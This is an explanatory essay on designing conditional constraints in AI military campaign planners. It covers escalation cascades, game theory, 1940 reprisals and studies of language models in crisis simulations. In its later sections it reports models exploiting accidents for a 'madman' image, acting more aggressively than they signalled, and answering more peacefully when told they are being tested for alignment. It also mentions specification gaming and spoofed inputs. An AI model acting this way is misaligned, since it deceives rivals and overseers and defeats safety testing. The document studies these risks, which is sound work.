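# Designing conditional constraints in AI campaign planners to resist escalation cascades

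## What a conditional constraint in an AI campaign planner is

An AI campaign planner is an AI system that proposes or sequences military operations to further a commander's aims. A conditional constraint is a limit on what the planner can propose that applies only while a stated condition holds. For example, a commander might instruct the planner not to attack power stations unless the enemy does so first. This constraint applies until the enemy strikes a power station, after which the planner may include attacks on power stations in its own plans.

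A planner relies on reports of what the enemy did, and those reports can be wrong, inflated or planted. Suppose a false report lifts the limit and the planner's side strikes a power station. The enemy knows it struck nothing, so it sees an unprovoked attack and may drop a limit of its own. An escalation cascade is a chain like this, in which each side treats the other's response as a new violation to answer.

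Designers can make a cascade less likely in several ways. They can require more evidence or human authorization before the limit lifts, and have the planner's side forgive some violations or wait before responding. They can also narrow what a violation unlocks and tell the enemy beforehand how the rule works. An adversary can exploit each of these safeguards. Very little published work treats them together for AI planners, so most of the relevant ideas come from game theory, the law of reprisals, AI safety research and simulated crises.

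### The rule as a procedure

The power-station rule fits in one English sentence, but a machine that has to apply it needs five steps.

1. Limit: the planner proposes no operation that strikes a power station.
2. Condition: the limit holds as long as the enemy has struck no power station on the planner's side.
3. Violation finding: a detector, meaning the people or system that decide whether a violation occurred, records a judgment that the enemy has broken the limit.
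4. Release: the limit lifts, in whole or in part, and power stations become available as targets.
5. Return to restraint: after a stated event or a stated time, the limit comes back into force.

The limit can fail because of its wording. A planner that searches for the most effective plan will eventually find options such as attacking the substation, cutting the gas pipeline that feeds the turbines or launching a cyberattack on the control room, and the words "strike a power station" clearly cover none of them. This problem is closely related to specification gaming, in which a system learns to pursue an objective slightly different from the one its overseers meant. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists specification gaming among the failures that researchers have already observed in experiments with the most capable general-purpose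 models.

The condition can also be ambiguous. A militia that the enemy arms may hit a power station, or air defences may knock a drone off course and onto a transformer. If the rule does not establish in advance whether such cases meet the condition, somebody will have to decide during the war, when the decision determines whether a list of newly attractive targets can be struck.

The violation finding is the step most exposed to deliberate attack because outside information enters there. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe adversaries who make a military AI system misjudge the situation by feeding it misleading inputs, such as spoofed sensor data. Human detectors are prone to what the same memo calls confirmation bias. They more readily accept an output that fits what they already expected, and in wartime people expect the worst of the enemy. A real violation can also be missed if an enemy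 destroys a power station on purpose and passes the strike off as an accident.

If the rule does not say how much a violation unlocks, one damaged transformer may open every power station in the country to attack. The everyday wording of the rule also has no fifth step. Once the enemy has struck first, the condition "unless the enemy strikes them first" stays true however well the enemy behaves later, so the rule, read literally, never restores the constraint.

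A developer can write the rule into a language model's instructions, and the model then interprets all five steps again each time it plans. Alternatively, a separate program can store the current state, restrained or released, and reject any plan that contains a forbidden target. This leaves the planner much less to interpret, but somebody still has to supply the finding that a violation occurred, and the program does not improve the quality of that finding.

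### What AI planners do today

The clearest public examples are American. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was developing a planning tool called Thunderforge with Scale AI (DefenseScoop, 2025). The unit expected the first deployments at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe to support campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment. The Indo-Pacific command later planned to use the tool for modelling and assessing courses of action in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*.

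The ambition grew in January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memo on the 9th of that month that set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it. Three other passages of the memo bear on conditional constraints, though it mentions none:

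- It ranks speed above caution, on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems that do not quite do what their operators intend.
- It orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts and to use models free of vendors' policies that might restrict lawful military applications. A limit that goes beyond the law, as the power-station rule may, would then have to come from the military itself and not from the company that built the model.
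- It asks for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Whoever tests a constraint on one model may find a different one running underneath it a month later.

The Department of War launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described it as human-supervised agents for operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors. It also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

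That assurance concerns the end of the process, but a conditional constraint works near the beginning, where it determines which options reach the commander. After a release, strikes on power stations would start to appear among the options, and a commander could pick one in good faith without having decided that the enemy broke the limit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write more generally that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They add that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover such systems.

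The pace of recent operations makes the gap more serious. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the user base of Maven, Palantir's targeting and command platform, had doubled since January to over 100,000 people. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington that same month. At the pace Stanley described, a false violation finding that stood for one day could shape hundreds of strikes.

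Oversight may be limited in any case. An intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Since then the public record has shrunk. In the autumn, after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the government, the department changed the name of the office that leads Agent Network to the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only its top two positions and no longer gave basic details of its priorities and structure. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm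 who runs the Maven program. The public knows Agent Network's purpose, its main contractors, the commands involved and the department's assurance about human control. Neither the January memo nor the June announcement mentions a limit that depends on enemy conduct, but the memo refers to further initiatives in classified annexes, and militaries usually keep their detailed rules of engagement secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any fielded planner already has conditional constraints.

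### Why make restraint conditional

More simply, a commander could tell the planner never to strike power stations, whatever the enemy does, or could set no limit beyond the law. Neither option needs a violation finding, so nobody can trigger a release by faking one.

The usual reason for giving up that simplicity is deterrence. An enemy that knows its power stations are permanently off limits can bomb the other side's grid without risking its own. It has a reason to hold back if the other side might respond in kind. Another reason is fairness. People left without power after an attack will ask why the attacker's cities should still have it, and soldiers may resent a limit that binds only them. Domestic politics also matters, because a leader who leaves a visible attack unanswered can look weak and lose office. A conditional rule lets that leader promise both restraint and retaliation.

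Of these arguments, deterrence is the strongest, but it works only if the enemy believes that the response will follow violations and nothing else. The fairness argument is weaker because it treats the two countries as the parties. The patients in a hospital that loses power did not order the first strike. Under an unconditional limit, the commander can still change the planner's orders, but an enemy violation does not change them automatically.

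One form of conditional restraint has an old name in the law of war, the belligerent reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act of war done to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. Because its purpose is compliance rather than revenge, it should end when the enemy complies. The law limits who may order a reprisal, what warning must come first, whom it may target and how severe it may be. A release need not be a reprisal. Some power stations are lawful military targets, for instance because they supply an arms factory, and a side that spares those does so as policy, which it may lawfully change. If the station is protected civilian property, a strike on it could be lawful only as a reprisal, if at all. Reprisals for violations that never occurred also long predate AI. In October 1914 three Germans died in a misunderstanding at Naulila, a post on the border of Portuguese Angola, and German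 forces raided it in retaliation. An arbitral tribunal later rejected Germany's defence, in part because the deaths had broken no rule of international law.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study conditional restraint with a simple model, the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two sides, A and B, each choose to cooperate (here, to spare power stations) or defect (to strike them). The table lists A's points first, then B's.

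| | B spares | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A spares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A strikes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each side does better by striking, which earns it 5 instead of 3 if the other side spares and 1 instead of 0 if the other side strikes. But if both sides follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got from mutual restraint. These numbers are conventional, and any payoffs in the same order would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, though theorists usually also require that two rounds of mutual restraint (3 + 3) be worth more than taking turns at striking (5 + 0).

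Repetition changes the incentives because each side can respond to the other's earlier moves. In tit-for-tat, the best-known conditional strategy, a side spares in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Suppose that after each round the war continues for another with probability *w*. A side that strikes once against a tit-for-tat opponent and then returns to restraint gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so it benefits only if 3*w* is less than 2, or *w* is below two thirds. A side that strikes in every round gains 2 points at once but loses 2 in each later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3, so it benefits only if *w* is below one half. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters both kinds of attack as long as the chance of another round is at least two thirds, but the deterrent weakens when the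 war is likely to end soon.

The same table also covers the two simpler rules. If a planner always spares and its enemy always strikes, the enemy gets 5 points a round and the planner's side gets 0. If two planners have no limit and each strikes whenever that earns more points in the current round, both strike from the start and get 1 point a round each, which is where an escalation cascade would have ended.

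This arithmetic assumes that each side does what it intends and correctly sees what the other did. Noise means errors in carrying out an act or in perceiving the other side's act. In an error of execution, a missile aimed at a fuel depot may hit the power station next door, and both sides can see the damage. In an error of perception, an analyst may mistake an accidental transformer fire for sabotage, so only one side believes there was an attack. In either case, a side playing tit-for-tat responds to the error as if it were deliberate. If A wrongly believes that B struck, A strikes in the next round, B copies that strike in the round after, and they keep alternating until another error breaks the pattern. Neither side wanted to strike first, but each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it would have had under peace.

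The model omits the allies and proxies found in real wars and the civilians who lose electricity. It also treats the two grids as equally valuable and equally vulnerable, which they rarely are. The thresholds of two thirds and one half would change with different payoffs. The model is still useful because it shows that the strategy's readiness to retaliate both deters attacks and makes noise dangerous.

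### False releases and missed violations

A rule that responds to violations can go wrong in two ways. A false release is a response to a violation that did not happen, was an accident or was committed by someone else. If a conditional constraint had governed the German forces near Naulila, their raid would have been a false release. A missed violation is a real, deliberate violation that leads to no release. In the game, a false release ends a peace worth 3 points a round to each side. A missed violation gives the enemy 5 points and the restrained side 0, and suggests to the enemy that it could do the same again.

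With a fixed body of evidence, a designer can usually make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. If the detector requires near certainty, fewer false reports will lift the limit, but more genuine attacks will go unanswered. Better sensors and investigators can reduce both errors at once, but some doubtful cases will remain, and adversaries will try to create more of them. A third party that wants a wider war can stage a strike on a power station, hoping to cause a false release. An enemy that wants to bomb power stations without lifting the limit will disguise its strikes as accidents, hoping to cause a missed violation. The designer has to choose one rule without knowing which of these adversaries the planner will face.

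## How one false report can set off a chain of reprisals

Two sides that both play tit-for-tat can keep the peace indefinitely if neither makes a mistake. The table shows what happens when A and B each make one, with the same payoffs as before. In round 2, A means to spare B's power stations, but a stray missile hits one. In round 6, B makes the same kind of error.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Why |
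|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spares | spares | 3, 3 | peace |
| 2 | strikes | spares | 5, 0 | A's missile goes astray |
| 3 | spares | strikes | 0, 5 | each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | strikes | spares | 5, 0 | the same |
| 5 | spares | strikes | 0, 5 | the same |
| 6 | strikes | strikes | 1, 1 | A copies B's strike; B strikes by accident |
| 7 | strikes | strikes | 1, 1 | each copies the other's last move |

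Rounds 2 to 5 are an echo, in which one accidental strike leads the two sides to strike in turn. The second error, B's mistake in round 6, turns the echo into continuous mutual strikes. If A's planned strike in that round had failed to launch instead, both sides would have spared each other and peace would have returned. In every round of the echo, one side means to strike and the other means to spare, so a second error is as likely to restore peace as to start continuous mutual strikes.

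The model uses simultaneous rounds for convenience. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) studied a version in which the players take turns, which is closer to two air forces trading raids. In that version, B answers the accidental strike, A answers B, and every later move is a strike until another error interrupts the sequence. Each side then gets 1 point a round, compared with an average of 2.5 during the echo in the simultaneous game.

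### What a small error rate does in the long run

Suppose again that both sides move simultaneously in each round, and that each move has a small probability *e* of coming out wrong, in either direction. B copies A's round 1 move in round 2, A copies that move in round 3, and so on. B's first move starts a separate line of copies. After enough copies, the latest move in a line has almost nothing to do with the first. Starting from peace, the probability that a move is a strike after *n* chances of error is (1 − (1 − 2*e*)^*n*) / 2, which approaches one half as *n* grows.

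When two independent lines are each as likely to carry a strike as not, the four possible outcomes of a round become equally likely, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the same result for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Because the result does not depend on the size of *e*, Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, could show that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, checked Molander's claim by simulating matches of 500 rounds at a range of noise levels. A tit-for-tat player scored the same against another tit-for-tat player as against an opponent that chose at random.

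The damage arrives sooner when errors are more frequent. If 1% of moves go wrong, the expected payoff is 2.90 after 10 rounds, 2.58 after 50 and 2.38 after 100. At a tenth of that error rate, the decline takes about ten times as long. A short war between sides that rarely make errors could end before the payoff falls much.

The figure of 2.25 also depends on the errors being symmetric, and in wartime they may not be. If each side is three times as likely to strike when it should have spared as to spare when it should have struck, each strikes in three quarters of all rounds, and the average falls to about 1.69. If the ratio is reversed, the average rises to about 2.69. Between two tit-for-tat players, a detector that treats doubtful cases as harmless therefore does much better than one that treats them as attacks. However, this calculation leaves out the risk that an enemy will exploit that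 leniency to strike without reprisal.

In experiments reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, noise also lowered people's cooperation when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat. Strategies that sometimes forgive a strike can restore much of the lost cooperation.

### How long a chain lasts

Tit-for-tat answers every strike, but governments let some pass. Let *q* be the probability that a hostile act draws an answer, and let the two sides take turns. One false act counts as 1. An answer follows with probability *q*, an answer to that answer with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of acts, including the first, is

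1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.5, the average chain has 2 acts. At 0.9 it has 10, and at 0.99 it has 100. At *q* = 1, which is tit-for-tat, the chain never ends. These values of *q* are illustrative, and chain lengths vary widely around the averages. At 0.9, about half of all chains stop within 7 acts, while roughly one in eight continues past 20.

A designer controls only one of the two sides, but that side can keep the chain short even if the other answers every act. If A commits the false act, B answers each of A's acts with probability *b*, and A answers each of B's with probability *a*, the expected total is (1 + *b*) / (1 − *ab*) acts. When B always answers, the chain averages 20 acts if A answers nine times in ten and 4 if A answers half the time.

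The formula assumes that each act draws at most one answer, which can fail in a real war. If one force on each side responds with probability 0.6, the expected number of acts is 2.5. But if two allied forces each respond to the same strike with that probability, and every act draws 1.2 answers on average, the expected number of acts has no limit. Two planners on the same side could cause this by acting on the same false report, even if neither is especially aggressive.

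The formula also counts acts rather than damage, so it does not capture responses that grow more severe. It assumes that no new accident occurs during the chain. The most doubtful assumption is that *q* is constant, since anger or public pressure may raise it as the chain goes on, and exhaustion may lower it. Researchers have begun to study the tendency of AI planners to retaliate in simulated crises.

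### Errors of execution, errors of perception and machine speed

A stray missile and a misread fire can start the same echo, but they leave the sides with different things to argue about.

After a stray missile strike, the two sides dispute whether it was intentional. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a tournament in which game-playing programs sometimes made accidental moves. The wrong move went into the record and determined the score, and neither program could distinguish the other's accidental moves from its deliberate ones. In war, the side that fired may well know that it made a mistake, and can then admit it.

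After an error of perception, the sides disagree about whether anything happened. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) models this by giving each player a private signal of the other's move. Even when both cooperate, one, both or neither may receive a bad signal. If B cooperates but A receives a bad signal and strikes, B cannot apologise for an accident, because there was none. B can only deny the attack that A believes it saw, and a guilty enemy would deny it too.

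Either kind of error takes time to sort out. After an unexpected move, Au and Nau's program waited a few rounds to see whether the behaviour persisted, and meanwhile played as if the other player had not changed. It sometimes lost points because it was slow to punish a real change, but Au and Nau judged this less harmful than falling into mutual defection, which was hard for the program to escape. A human investigation involves a similar wait, but it takes hours or days, and the other side keeps acting in the meantime.

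At machine speed, more rounds of reprisal fit into the time investigators need to discover that a report was false. Suppose they need 24 hours, *q* is 0.9, and the discovery ends the chain. If each answer takes 12 hours, an average of 2.7 acts will have occurred by then. If each answer takes one hour, the average is 9.3, out of the 10 expected if the chain ran its course, so the discovery comes too late to prevent most of them.

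Planning speed is only one factor. The Pentagon promised options within seconds when it announced Agent Network, but aircraft still have to fly to their targets, so very short rounds are likelier in cyber operations. Automation could also speed up the checking of reports. The risk depends on how many reprisals fit into the time a correction takes, and that number grows when a military automates its planning faster than its investigations. Automation may also raise *q* if it removes the people who would have let a doubtful incident pass.

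### London and Berlin, 1940

Popular histories often present the bombing of London and Berlin in 1940 as a chain of this kind. According to the World History Encyclopedia, German bombs dropped on London by mistake began a tit-for-tat bombing of civilian areas that escalated for the rest of the war.

On the night of August 24, about a dozen German bombers bombed London. They were probably aiming for targets to the east, such as the aircraft works at Rochester and the oil tanks at Thameshaven, and Hitler had forbidden attacks on the capital without his express permission. The next night Britain sent bombers to Berlin. According to *Berlin, Germany, France*, a web history of the raids, about half of the 103 aircraft on operations that night went there, found thick cloud and did almost no damage inside the city. British bombers returned on August 28, 30 and 31. On September 4, Hitler promised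 "hundredfold vengeance", and on September 7 some 300 German bombers attacked London in daylight, beginning the Blitz.

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) accepts that the stray bombs set off "a chain of reprisals" that ended any hope of restraint in strategic bombing. Yet he doubts that Churchill simply misread the accident. A raid by twelve aircraft that killed four people hardly looked like a deliberate decision to attack London, and Churchill had asked in July about bombing Berlin, with September 1 as a planning date. Legro also mentions a claim, based on one uncorroborated interview, that British intelligence had intercepted Hitler's ban on bombing London.

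*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a RAND Corporation study, gives a different account of the British side. It concludes that British leaders must have taken the attack as deliberate, because German aircraft had already bombed other port cities and Britain expected an invasion at any moment. The disagreement matters for the design of safeguards because better evidence might have stopped a government that was honestly mistaken, but would have done little to stop one that suspected an accident and wanted to bomb Berlin anyway.

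Even the claim that London was bombed by accident is disputed. HistoryNet quotes the Battle of Britain Historical Society, which points out that bombs fell on different parts of London several hours apart and in places that do not fit a single group of lost aircraft.

The German half of the chain is weaker still. Sallagar concludes that the stray bombs may have triggered the assault on London but did not cause it. On June 30, almost two months earlier, General Alfred Jodl, a senior planner in Hitler's high command, had proposed "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals". A draft directive of August 13 suggested a ruthless air attack on London, if possible on the day before the invasion. The historian Richard Overy goes further on OUPblog, noting that the RAF had been striking targets in or near German towns since the night of May 11, whenever conditions allowed, and that people in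 western Germany wanted reprisals by September. German commanders had already ordered the London raids to prepare for invasion. Calling the first raid vengeance was a way to quiet complaints at home.

These documents suggest that London would probably have been bombed even without the events of August 24, but they do not settle why the assault began when it did. Sallagar found no record of the discussions behind Hitler's decision and allows that Hitler may have made it in a rage after the Berlin raids. The model therefore fits the first British raid on Berlin reasonably well, if Churchill was sincere, and explains at most the timing of the German assault. It does not fit the number of raids, because Britain raided Berlin four times after one night of bombs on London and the formula allows only one reprisal.

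Other incidents in the same war show how far *q* can vary. When British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in May, possibly by accident, Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly blamed the early raids on someone losing his head. When Polish forces used mustard gas at the Jasło bridge in 1939, the German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943, German bombs struck an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. Legro says some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers died, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies first tried to hide the incident. Legro argues that armed forces seize on incidents that favour the kind of war they already want to fight. The RAF believed in strategic bombing, while neither side's military was keen on using gas.

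### Escalation by choice

Jodl's phrase points to the main objection to this argument, which is that wars also escalate because leaders decide that escalation will help them, and such leaders need no false report. Sallagar argues that British leaders wrongly assumed the Nazis shared their idea of measured retaliation, when the Nazis called whatever they wished to do a reprisal. If that is right, an escalation can match the table at the start of this section exactly even though the supposed violations did not cause it.

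The objection is sound, and it limits what the safeguards can achieve. A more accurate finding on whether a violation occurred can prevent an escalation only if the commander would have held back on learning the truth. A commander who wants the power stations destroyed regardless can cancel the constraint even after the report is corrected. Safeguards in A's planner also can't stop B from bombing A's cities for its own reasons.

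A safeguard that prevents an unfounded strike has a small effect, because it removes a pretext for leaders who already intend to escalate. Such leaders often want a pretext for their public or their allies, and the care German leaders took over the word "reprisal" suggests that they saw value in one. In 1940, though, the RAF's raids on western Germany would have given them another.

This evidence doesn't give a reliable percentage of escalations that safeguards could prevent. Legro studied three wartime limits, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on the bombing of civilians and on gas. Accidents occurred under all three, but only the limit on gas held, and accidents were not always the main reason the other two collapsed. In the exchange over London and Berlin, the safeguards could perhaps have prevented the British raid of August 25 and, less probably, delayed the German assault.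 They would probably not have saved London from bombing. It is fair to expect that safeguards in an AI campaign planner can prevent escalations that neither side would have chosen with accurate information, and some of those for which a leader needs an excuse.

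## How language models behave when provoked in simulated crises

A planner built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might show restraint even without a rule requiring it. Developers train commercial models to avoid harmful answers. If that training makes a model less likely to recommend bombing a power station, it might also make the model slower to respond to a false report that the enemy bombed one. In an early test, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models of the time in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases this included nuclear strikes. Later tests have found restraint in some models, but it varies with deadlines, small changes of wording and the language in which the model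 reasons.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

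The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder of 30 options. Payne numbered the options from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities), but the models saw only the descriptions. The eight options below zero are concessions, and at zero all forces return to their positions before the crisis. All-out conventional war is at 100, talk of using nuclear weapons begins at 125, the first nuclear strike on a military target is at 450, and a threat against the enemy's major cities is at 850.

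Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15% chance of ending up one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident learned of it, while the rival just saw a more violent act. Like the stray missile, this is an error of execution, but here the rival cannot investigate it.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models chose was returning to starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of cases. Payne's models did sometimes move from a higher level of violence to a lower one, and a planner following the power-station rule would be making the same kind of reduction if it went back to sparing power stations. Proposing a ceasefire, however, counts as a concession on the ladder, so the games give no example of it.

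Threats seldom made rivals back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them and held its level or escalated after the rest. GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the 285 and often failed to carry them out, so the 27% figure mostly reflects how rivals treated a player known for bluffing. The figure also can't be used to estimate *q*, the probability that a hostile act draws a response, because a rival that held its level may have been following its own plan. Actual moves at the nuclear level were no more effective than threats, since rivals de-escalated after only 25% of them.

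GPT-5.2 and Claude acted within 50 points of their signals about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the ladder, however, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had signaled, so a rival that trusted Claude because of its low-level record would often have underestimated what it was about to do.

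### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation ladder was 175 in the open-ended games (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) and 900 in the games with a deadline (between threatening cities and a final warning). Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every deadline game it played.

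The repeated prisoner's dilemma predicts a change in this direction, since a known last round removes the reason for restraint. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the final turn of one game, writing that "there is no future turn to recover" and choosing a nuclear strike. A campaign planner will often work to a deadline, such as the start of winter or a scheduled ceasefire, so tests without a deadline could make a model look safer than it is.

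Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the rival that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Some instead wrote about how to benefit from the accident. After one accident, Gemini noted that the rival must now think it more reckless than it was, and added, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception". Rivals attributed accidents to their opponent's character. After an accident on Claude's side, for example, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having "a consistent escalation bias". GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised its action above the level it had chosen, which was 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

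Payne compares the misreading to the well-known human error of explaining other people's acts by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The design of the simulation probably contributed. Each turn, a model saw a record of its rival's recent signals and actions, with warning labels on actions that went far beyond the signals. The worst stayed visible for ten turns or more under the heading "significant past deceptions". An accident that lifted an action far above its signal would have gone into the same record, so a model that took it for deceit was partly repeating the log's own label. A military could easily build the same fault into a planner by keeping a log of violations with no way to mark accidents.

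### How much the game itself explains

The sample is only twenty-one games. Each pair of different models met six times, and GPT-5.2's two medians rest on six appearances without a deadline and eight with one. Payne acknowledges the small sample and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. In one, players read that the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". The jump from 175 to 900 therefore combines the effects of the deadline and a much more alarming scenario, although the direction was the same in all four deadline scenarios.

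The scoring also rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game, so a model that offered a concession would usually have lost territory immediately. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* adds that accidents could only push actions upward, and only once a game had reached nuclear levels, which biased the outcomes towards catastrophe. This is a good objection to Payne's totals for nuclear war, but a weaker one to the finding about disclosure, since the models never explained themselves in the 46 cases where they could have.

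Models were less aggressive in a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, though they threatened it in 8 to 22%. These were single questions, with no rival making moves and no territory to win. The contrast suggests that much of the violence in Payne's games came from the exchange of moves and the scoring, and less from a settled readiness to use nuclear weapons. A planner in a real war would also face a series of moves and would probably have a measure of success to pursue, so the benchmark's lower rates are not obviously more relevant than Payne's results.

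The benchmark's most useful result for a designer is that models often answered the same question inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear response in at least one of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in at least one other. Given the same evidence of a reported violation, a planner this inconsistent might recommend no response one hour and retaliation the next.

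### Noise in repeated games

The prisoner's dilemma tests models on payoffs alone, without the Cold War setting's talk of prestige and national survival. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran models through tournaments of the game and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so greatly lowered their payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection and ignored how likely another round was. In a war with unreliable reports, an unforgiving player does more harm than one playing tit-for-tat, because after one false report it will keep striking for the rest of the war. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites studies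 in which both humans and language models found trust hard to restore after a betrayal.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested the effect of noise directly. Four models released in 2025 and 2026 wrote strategies for the repeated game, intended to be cooperative, neutral or aggressive, under three styles of prompt. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs from the table of the two power grids. In a simulated population of 12 players, high scorers gradually replaced low scorers until only one of the three attitudes was left. Without noise, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. With noise that made 10% of moves come out wrong, aggressive strategies took over more often than before in all twelve. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plainest prompt, they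 took over in 24% of runs, up from 2%.

An error rate of 10% is high, and part of this shift would happen to any strategies that copy the opponent's last move, whether or not a model wrote them. The models also wrote their strategies beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how a model reacts in the moment. It is still relevant to a planner whose developers ask a language model to draft the retaliation rule, because a draft that works well in a simulation without errors could fail when reports are wrong.

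*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many recent rounds of a game language-model agents could see, from none to 80, and concludes that longer recall erodes cooperation among them. If this also holds for AI planners, giving them a full history of enemy violations, as any staff officer would want, could make retaliation more likely.

### Role-play and newer models

A model that escalates in a wargame may well be playing a part, imitating the many thrillers and Cold War histories in its training data in which leaders refuse to back down. This is still a concern for campaign planners, because they also receive a role, a situation and a list of forces in text. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame in which the models' answers could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts.

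Role-play can also make a model look gentler than it is. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the same question was preceded by a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower scores. The chance of success had the largest influence on the answers of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence in 12 models once it was included. None of the scenarios involved a provocation, so they do not measure retaliation, but they show that a planner can pass a safety test it recognises and then apply a different standard in service.

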